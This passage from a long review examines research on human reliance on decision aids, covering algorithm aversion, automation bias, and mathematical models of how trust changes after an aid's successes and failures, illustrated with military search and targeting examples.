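| Square root of the error | 2 | 1.5 | Colleague |

Under the square-root rule, the operator would prefer the colleague as long as the colleague's bad estimates were off by less than 16 minutes. At 16 minutes, the operator would be indifferent between the two, even though the colleague's average error would be 8 minutes, twice the algorithm's.

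Uncertainty makes the algorithm's advantage feel smaller. In a very predictable situation, the algorithm might be exactly right while a second colleague is always off by 2 minutes, which is a difference of 1.4 in felt loss. If unpredictable traffic adds 10 minutes to both errors, the algorithm is off by 10 minutes and the colleague by 12, and the difference in felt loss shrinks to 0.3. The algorithm is still 2 minutes better, but its advantage now feels about a fifth as large, so even a mild preference for human judgement could outweigh it.

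According to a summary by Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, participants in the experiments chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As outcomes became less predictable, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They cared more about which source was more likely to be perfect than about average performance, and they believed that they were more likely to be perfect than the algorithm.

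In other experiments, participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect prediction, even though it was also more likely to make a bad one. Because both options were models, a dislike of machines cannot explain this preference.

Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of the errors. If the operator has to close a road during the one minute when the convoy passes, an estimate off by 4 minutes is as useless as one off by 9, and the colleague who is right half the time is the better guide. If the estimate determines how long a unit has to evacuate, an error of 9 minutes may be far worse than one of 4.

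Diminishing sensitivity also applies as an explanation only where errors differ in size. In the building search, a judgement is either right or wrong, so whoever is right more often also causes less felt loss. It therefore cannot explain why an operator who is right 70% of the time would overrule an aid that is right 90% of the time.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of lay people. Participants tended to predict the most likely outcome, whereas many statistical models are built to avoid large errors and so predict the average. Suppose a convoy has a 75% chance of arriving in 20 minutes and a 25% chance of arriving in 140, because a bridge may be down. An aid that minimises squared error would display the average, 50 minutes, and would never be exactly right. An aid that displayed 20 would be right 75% of the time. Participants also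 preferred models built with diminishing sensitivity to error, in which each extra minute of error counts for less than the one before. Designers might therefore reduce aversion to an aid by showing the most likely value, if large errors are tolerable.

The 2025 studies support the idea that people care most about small errors, but they come from one of the two researchers who proposed it. They also examine preferences within a given task, so they do not retest whether people abandon algorithms as outcomes become harder to predict.

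### Targets, perfection and control

People may also compare an algorithm with a target instead of with whoever would decide in its place. An operator who thinks an aid should be right 99% of the time may reject one that is right 90% of the time and rely on their own judgment, which is right 70% of the time.

People set such targets very high. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had not yet seen any predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and participants got about 2. Participants who had watched the model still expected it to get 15 or 16 right. This evidence is indirect, because Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether missing a target caused people to reject the model.

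Targets and diminishing sensitivity may be related, since Dietvorst suggests that people could learn to value only near-perfect answers in settings that reward only the top performers. But they need different remedies. Telling operators how accurate any forecaster could be might correct an unrealistic target. It would have less effect on operators who know the algorithm is better on average but still prefer to gamble on being exactly right.

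In 1986, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that people reject algorithms because they think algorithms are bound to err but humans can be perfect. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are evidence against this. In the studies where they asked participants about both the model and the human, every group thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. Even among people who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, only some chose the model: 63% of those who had not seen it perform and 55% of those who had.

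That result is hard to explain by diminishing sensitivity too, because people who thought the model was both more accurate and more often perfect had no reason on either count to choose themselves. They may have done so partly because the model's perceived lead had narrowed. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 14 more states exactly right than they would, while those who had watched it expected 6 or 7 more. But they still expected the model to do better, so seeing an algorithm err seems to put people off for some other reason as well.

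Loss of control may be one reason people reject better algorithms. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and someone who sees a model as rigid may want to be able to intervene. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict school pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

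A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting a model by 2 percentiles can do little when it is off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than a real chance to correct it. People who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately than those who could not, because more of them used it. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's predictions if they could modify them, so the wish for control is not specific to algorithms.

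*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the finding that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. Its 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When they could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they could not. Average error fell from 128 bicycles to 110. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice.

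A military aid that estimates distances, numbers or arrival times could allow limited adjustments of this kind, but one that displays "clear" or "occupied" could not, because any change to its answer reverses it.

### When people prefer algorithms

Other experiments have found that people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the figure was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The pattern was similar for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 and 0.21) and of whether one stranger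 would find another attractive (0.38 and 0.26). Other researchers, asked by Logg and colleagues to guess the outcome of the attraction experiment, predicted aversion.

People can trust an algorithm more than a human adviser and still trust it less than its accuracy warrants. In one experiment, participants estimated the weight of a man who weighed 164 pounds. The advice they received was almost perfect, but even those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it on average.

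The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes also tended to choose it, and aversion appeared once people had watched it perform. An operator may therefore trust a new aid at first and lose that trust over the first few visible errors.

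Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who saw no record of past performance. They found that 88% chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant, and 66% did when it was their own judgement. Part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself. An operator deciding whether to accept a recommendation is always choosing between the algorithm and their own judgement.

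Personal characteristics seem to have less consistent effects. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier findings that older people and women are more averse to algorithms and that more educated people are more accepting of them, but age made no difference in the weight-guessing experiment.

Expertise has a clearer effect. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, on the weight task and on forecasts about car sales, sanctions and Brexit. The online participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were reluctant to take advice in general, not just from algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

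At least one study has included future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI or to a human analyst and could change their answer.

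Kahn and colleagues expected military training to reduce algorithm aversion, but both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44% to 45% of cases. The cadets changed their answers about as often on the AI's advice as on a human analyst's. But they switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way.

The comparison between cadets and civilians is imperfect because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also did better in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), so they had more reason to keep their own answers. The figures for rejected advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. They do not show how cadets treat a better aid when the available evidence cannot determine the answer.

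## Why people accept wrong advice from reliable aids

Operators can also err by following an aid when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, divides such mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, an operator might see movement behind a window and still accept the aid's report of "clear." In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. An operator might never look at that window because the aid did not mark it.

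### How trust in an aid leads to errors

One cause of both errors is reduced checking, which researchers call complacency. An operator who has compared the aid's answers with the thermal images fifty times without finding a mistake has little reason to look as carefully the fifty-first time. The operator spends the time saved on the radio or the next building, and this causes no problems until the aid makes a mistake.

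An operator who checks the images may still explain away what they see. They may dismiss movement at a window as a curtain or a camera fault because the display reads "clear". This operator has the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight, so more images would help them less than they would help someone who had stopped looking.

Omissions are harder to correct because nothing draws attention to them. If an aid lists only suspicious buildings and misses one, the operator has no recommendation to disagree with. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a similar problem in targeting. In classic automation bias, a commander can see several plausible targets but picks the wrong one by giving the system's recommendation too much weight. A fast AI-enabled workflow can also remove options before the commander knows there was a choice. The commentary attributes the problem more to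 institutions that reward speed than to the software.

Operators who rely on an aid to monitor a situation may also lose track of it and be unprepared when the aid fails, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* were. Over months, they may lose their skill at reading thermal images, because the aid does most of that work and they get less practice.

People can also learn an aid's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI that gave consistently wrong advice on one type of sample. They kept misclassifying those samples after the researchers removed the AI, and the error spread to ambiguous samples. If participants had merely been slow to resume using their own judgement, their errors should have declined over the unaided trials, but they did not. Participants seem to have learned a wrong rule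 rather than forgotten a skill for lack of practice.

Tiredness can make people worse at noticing their own errors. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that participants were more confident in their false alarms when tired. Tiredness did not change how they used the automatic cues, and their use of the cues was reasonably well calibrated. The cues did not improve threat detection when participants were alert.

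### Why a better aid's failures are harder to catch

Suppose checking one of the aid's answers takes 2 minutes and always reveals an error, while an overlooked error wastes 60 minutes. Checking the answers for 1,000 buildings takes 2,000 minutes. If the aid is right 90% of the time, checking prevents 100 errors and saves 6,000 minutes, so it is worth doing. If the aid is right 99% of the time, checking prevents only 10 errors and saves 600 minutes, which is less time than the checking takes. An operator who follows this reasoning would check every answer from the less reliable aid and catch all its errors, but would accept all 10 wrong answers from the more reliable one.

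That operator has chosen well, but would count as complacent in a study that measured only how many failures they caught. *The Development of Overtrust*, for example, asked people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot while on holiday. They could call to check on the feeding, but calling meant missing a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and people who had skipped the call were counted as overtrusting. Whether they trusted the robot too much depends on how likely a failure seemed and how much they valued the cat. In a military search, overlooking an error may be far worse than losing 60 minutes. If it were as bad as losing 600 minutes, it would be worth checking even the aid that is right 99% of the time.

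A better aid also makes the operator's objections less credible. The table assumes that an operator is right about 70% of buildings and their errors are independent of the aid's.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid's errors per 1,000 buildings | Errors the operator disputes | Correct answers the operator disputes | Share of disputes in which the operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 240 | 37% |
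| 90% | 100 | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 297 | 2% |

The operator sees equally well in every row and notices 7 in 10 of the aid's errors. But the operator makes about 4 mistaken objections for every correct one with the 90% aid, and about 42 with the 99% aid. An operator who has learned that their objections are nearly always mistaken will tend to dismiss the correct ones too.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the review compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so the steadiness could be the cause. Occasional periods of lower accuracy may keep people checking the aid's advice.

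Errors can do a lot of damage when they follow a run of correct advice, as an experiment on mammograms shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

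| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, so at least some of the mammograms must have contained evidence that a skilled reader could use. Even so, the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

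Wrong advice has lowered accuracy less in other studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the feedback would help overall if the AI were right more than about 26% of the time. Among students, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, which raises the break-even point to about 42%. Participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the feedback, which may have protected them from incorrect feedback.

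### When deference is reasonable

An operator who follows wrong advice has not necessarily made a bad decision. Let *p* be the operator's justified confidence in their own answer about this building, and *q* the aid's accuracy on buildings like it. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds that the aid is right are:

*q*(1 − *p*) : *p*(1 − *q*)

These odds favour the aid whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, an operator who is 70% sure should accept the answer of an aid that is right 90% of the time, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. An operator who has clearly seen a person at the window, and is rightly 99% sure, should reject the aid's answer of "clear", because accepting it would mean ignoring available evidence.

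To tell the two apart, an experiment has to establish what participants had reason to believe about the aid's accuracy and how strong their own evidence was. The mammogram study does this only in part. Someone who had no prior opinion of a system and saw it get 10 out of 10 right could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time, by a standard rule for estimating a rate from a short record. An inexperienced reader who was less than 92% sure of their own rating had good reason to defer. Deference by the very experienced readers is harder to justify, but nobody knows how sure they were of each rating.

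### Random advice in a simulated drone task

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a robot gave advice unrelated to the truth, the first with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and the second with 423 US adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation caused by a drone strike.

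In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol had been on it and how confident they were. The robot randomly agreed with them half the time and disagreed the other half. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

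| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

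In the half of rounds in which the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points among the students and 23.7 among the online adults. Across all rounds, the loss was roughly half as large. Participants reversed "enemy" more readily than "civilian", so the robot's disagreement prevented strikes more easily than it caused them.

The robot's human likeness mattered little. Students reversed their answers about as often with a life-sized humanoid in the room as with the same robot projected on a screen. Online, the reversal rate was 67.9% for an animated humanoid, 68.9% for a box-like machine that talked similarly, and 65.1% for the same machine when it gave its verdicts as text. The small difference seems to come from conversation rather than a human-looking body.

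Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to overtrust unreliable AI. Participants did trust the robot more than its performance warranted, but they had few ways to tell. The robot told them that it could process such images but might make mistakes. Online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Students who kept their answers against the robot's advice had been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who switched. People who believe that an aid is better than they are should behave in much this way, keeping the answers they are surest of.

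Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But someone who thinks they are right 55% of the time and the robot 90% of the time should expect about 5.5 disagreements in 12 rounds. The robot disagreed 6 times, which would have given this person almost no evidence that it was faulty.

The experiments cannot distinguish reasonable deference from neglect of evidence, because once the symbol had vanished, participants could check the robot's answer only against a faint memory. The robot also had no record of success, so the results show how far people will trust an unfamiliar machine when they doubt themselves, rather than how far they will rely on an aid that has proved accurate over months.

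### AI experience and reliance in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Their 2022 survey used a fictional AI and included about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants did the same aircraft identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to the West Point cadets. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden, and received advice in most of them. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described its source as extensively tested.

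Horowitz and Kahn combined measures of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

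The top of that curve is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, and most people scored in the lowest third of the index. The researchers also did not assign people different levels of experience, so those with a background in AI may have differed in other ways.

The main measure also counts every switch, whether it made the answer right or wrong, so more switching is evidence of more reliance but not of automation bias. Some of the switching looks sensible. People switched more in the harder rounds, and those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so most people had little reason to prefer their own answers to those of a well-tested system.

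In a secondary analysis, Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches made on an algorithm's advice were corrections, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. Indiscriminate switching would produce about half, since both the advice and these people's first answers were right about half the time. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to follow it, though this comparison too could reflect other differences between them.

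Kahn and colleagues' later comparison of cadets and civilians comes closer to testing automation bias because it uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check their answers. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

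These figures seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 analysed. If so, many of the "rejections" of correct advice in both groups came from people who were already right and had nothing to change. This problem affects the finding about wrong advice less. Only someone whose first answer is right can be misled, so the cadets, who were better at the task, probably had more chances to be misled.

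Even here, people could not always use the evidence on the screen. The civilians got barely half of the practice rounds right, even with the whole aircraft visible and no time limit. Deferring to an AI may have been reasonable for many of them. The cadets did much better in practice, so their few errors are more likely to be cases where they disregarded something they could have seen.

### Other studies of cadets and soldiers

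Studies of military participants have found less deference to AI than Holbrook and colleagues did. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The trainees watched filmed scenes through a simulated gunsight and decided whether to shoot a person who might be armed. Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

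The labels had no significant effect on decisions. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference. With so few participants, the second round could easily have missed a moderate effect. An unusually shaped camera, which was easy to mistake for a weapon, caused far more errors than wrong labels did.

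People may be easier to sway when no evidence can settle the question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of cadets with the robot and 48% with the human changed their answer. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

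Three months of working with the cadets evidently did not give the robot more influence over them than a person had. But the dilemma had no correct answer, so nobody can say which changes of mind were mistakes. Every cadet also received advice, so some might have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again.

The largest study of military personnel found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting aid, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid,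 especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It is weaker evidence about wrong advice, because comparing approval rates does not show whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. A soldier could approve fewer strikes when the aid recommends them than when an officer does, and still approve most of the strikes the aid recommends by mistake.

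## How trust changes after each success and failure

An operator's trust in an aid is partly a prediction of how well the aid will do next, and the operator can revise it after every case. Correct recommendations raise trust and wrong ones lower it. Most experiments measure trust only once, at the end, so they cannot show whether an operator's trust rose steadily or collapsed and recovered.

### Trust ratings after every case

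Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after each decision. They showed 150 pictures to 75 adults, aged 23 on average, and later tested them on 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one they had not. Participants picked the picture they remembered, read a recommendation from a simulated aid and then chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

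| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that failures moved trust roughly three times as far as successes did. Earlier experiments found the same imbalance with only one or two failures in a long run of successes, where a failure might stand out because it is rare. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants saw 12 failures in 40 cases, and the imbalance remained.

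A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's own first answer had been wrong, and by 1.2 points when it had been right. This is probably because advice that only confirms what an operator already thinks gives them little reason to value the aid. A skilled operator, who seldom needs correcting, may therefore come to trust the aid more slowly than a novice.

When participants' first answers were right, wrong advice lowered trust more if they followed it than if they ignored it (5.0 points versus 3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong either way. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, so they may have followed it when they trusted the aid most and had more trust to lose.

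### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this process with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which here act as running totals of good and bad experience:

Trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The starting values represent what the operator believed before using the aid. As the totals grow, each new case changes trust less.

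Suppose the operator in the building search starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and weights successes by 1 and failures by 3.

| Event | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 12 successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |

The second failure lowers trust by about half as much as the first, because the operator now has more experience of the aid. But it takes 12 more successes to return to 0.80, because trust is 0.80 when *a* is four times *b*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*.

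An aid that is right 90% of the time provides only 9 successes for each failure, so trust cannot stay at 0.80. Guo and Yang show that it settles at a level that depends only on the aid's reliability *r*, the success weight *s* and the failure weight *f*:

Long-run trust = *rs* ÷ (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If an operator weights failures three times as heavily as successes, their trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.90, the aid's actual reliability. The heavier weight on failures therefore keeps the operator undertrusting the aid however long they use it.

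The weights of 1 and 3 are illustrative. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people, failures generally had the larger weight. Their numerical example uses 50 for failures and 20 for successes, a ratio of 2.5.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that, on average, about three successes made up for one failure, fewer than the 12 in the example. After the last case, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. If trust had settled by then, the long-run formula implies that participants weighted failures about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 times as heavily as successes.

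People can react more strongly to failures than to successes without giving failures too much weight. If the operator in the example weighted both equally, a success would raise trust from 0.80 to 0.82, and a failure would lower it from 0.80 to 0.73, a change four times as large. This is because someone who already expects the aid to be right learns much more from a failure than from a success. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust also ended below the aid's accuracy in all three groups, which is better evidence of overweighting. But that comparison assumes that a participant who sets the trust slider to 57 believes the aid is right 57% of the time, which may not be true.

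### How well the model predicts individual ratings

In Guo and Yang's experiment, 39 participants steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats with help from an imperfect detector. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang's model predicted each person's ratings using data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had adapted them to use the detector's record without the operator's behaviour.

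The model was less accurate in a task much like the building search, with a typical error of 0.127. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 adults guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses. At each house, a drone recommended either entering directly, which was quicker, or sending in an armoured robot first, which was safer. The recommendation counted as a success if following it gave a better result than doing the opposite.

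The model does not fit everyone. Both teams found a group whose trust stayed low whatever happened ("disbelievers") and another whose trust swung widely ("oscillators"). Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same groups among 130 people who used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. They classed 91 people as updating their trust roughly as the model predicts, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the images.

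Identifying these people before a mission would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict each person's group from personality and expectations and were right 70% of the time. Assuming that everyone updates as the model predicts would have been right just as often, because 91 of the 130 people did.

### Recent failures and changes in reliability

In the Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. The model assigns the same trust to an operator who saw one failure followed by 12 successes as to one who saw 12 successes and has just seen a failure. Real operators are unlikely to trust the aid equally in both situations.

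Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight models using data from 240 students. The students classified ships with help from an aid, learned after each case whether the aid had been right, and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. Asking for a probability avoids the problem of interpreting a trust slider. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning.

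A Beta model that weighted successes and failures equally best described at most 9% of the students in any condition, counting only students for whom one model was clearly best. Unequal weights might have improved the fit, but they could not have reproduced the students' strong reactions to the most recent case.

The most successful model overall assumes that people keep two estimates, one slow and one fast. After each case, both move part of the way towards the latest result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. People report the slow estimate unless the two are far apart. A large gap suggests that the aid has changed, so they report the fast estimate instead. In one condition, the slow estimate moved 3% of the way on average and the fast one 35%, and people switched when the gap exceeded 0.31. The table applies those averages to an operator who starts at 0.80.

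| Event | Beta model (weights 1 and 3) | Two-speed model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First failure | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Second failure in a row | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Next success | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The two-speed operator almost ignores one failure, loses confidence after two in a row, and regains most of it after one success. Real judgements were noisier.

The difference between the models matters most when an aid deteriorates, for example because an enemy jams its sensors. Suppose the Beta operator has seen 100 cases with the 90% aid, so trust is 0.75. If the aid is then wrong in 5 of the next 10 cases, trust falls only to 0.69, because the long good record outweighs the recent failures. A two-speed operator can react much sooner, but may also abandon a good aid after two unlucky errors.

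A model in which people did not learn best described 7% to 47% of the students with a clear result, depending on the condition. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether evidence changes a person's stated belief from how far the belief moves.

### Severe failures and unclear outcomes

The Beta model gives every failure the same weight, whether the aid wastes a minute or sends a team unprepared into an occupied building. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of repeated robot failures, found that trust after a failure depended on its severity and that of the previous failure. The study detected no effect from a failure's position in the sequence, although the Beta model predicts that later failures matter less.

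Failures can also lower trust by much more than they did in the picture test. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), one failure by a robot lowered average trust by about 20 points in each of two tasks. Participants had little experience with the robot by then, and the Beta model predicts large drops in that situation.

The model also assumes that the operator learns immediately whether the aid was right, but in a building search they may never find out. Suppose the operator instead counts each disagreement with the aid as a failure by the aid. In the earlier example with independent errors, the two agree on only 66% of buildings. With weights of 1 and 3, trust would then settle at 0.39 instead of 0.75, and most of the supposed failures would be the operator's own mistakes.

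Even a visible outcome can be hard to interpret when luck affects it. In *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, Luo, Du and Yang studied 28 people who searched game maps for gold while avoiding pits and a monster. An assistant recommended each move, but good advice could still lead into a pit. Participants played five maps with only the recommendation and five with a display that listed every possible move, its risks and its expected score. They rated their trust from 1 to 9 after each map.

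Trust rose to about 8 over the five maps among people who had the display, but did not change significantly among those without it, ending at about 6.8. Luo and colleagues suggest that people without the display could not work out the assistant's strategy, so they learned little from experience. Averaging trust over all five maps would not have shown this difference in how it developed.

Luo and colleagues describe the higher trust as better calibrated, because the assistant on its own earned about 91% of the best possible score. That conclusion depends on the assistant being good, and the experiment did not test whether the display would also raise trust in a poor one. Participants accepted more recommendations with the display, but they accepted nearly all of them without it too, and their scores did not differ significantly.

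### A model based on memories of past cases

The Beta model gives an operator one level of trust for all conditions, but an operator might reasonably trust an aid when its data are fresh and distrust it when they are a day old. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) allows for this with a model of memory. The simulated operator stores a separate record of each case, with the information on the screen, the choice and the result. To judge a new case, it averages the results of past cases, giving more weight to recent, frequent or similar ones. A single memory loses half its strength each time its age quadruples.

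Lebiere and colleagues applied the model to a task in which people search an aerial image for a target through a drone interface. Before each search, they choose one of two helpers. An automated aid points towards the target immediately but is right only 70% of the time, while a human commander is always right but takes five seconds to answer. The screen shows the age of the data, the number of sensors that detected the target, or both, which indicate when the aid is likely to fail. The simulated operator picks the helper it expects to make the search faster.

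In an earlier experiment with 16 people, participants' average estimates of the aid's reliability ranged from 74% to 82%, depending on the information shown. The model's estimates were close, ranging from 77% to 81%, but this is not an independent test because the same team had used these data to develop the model.

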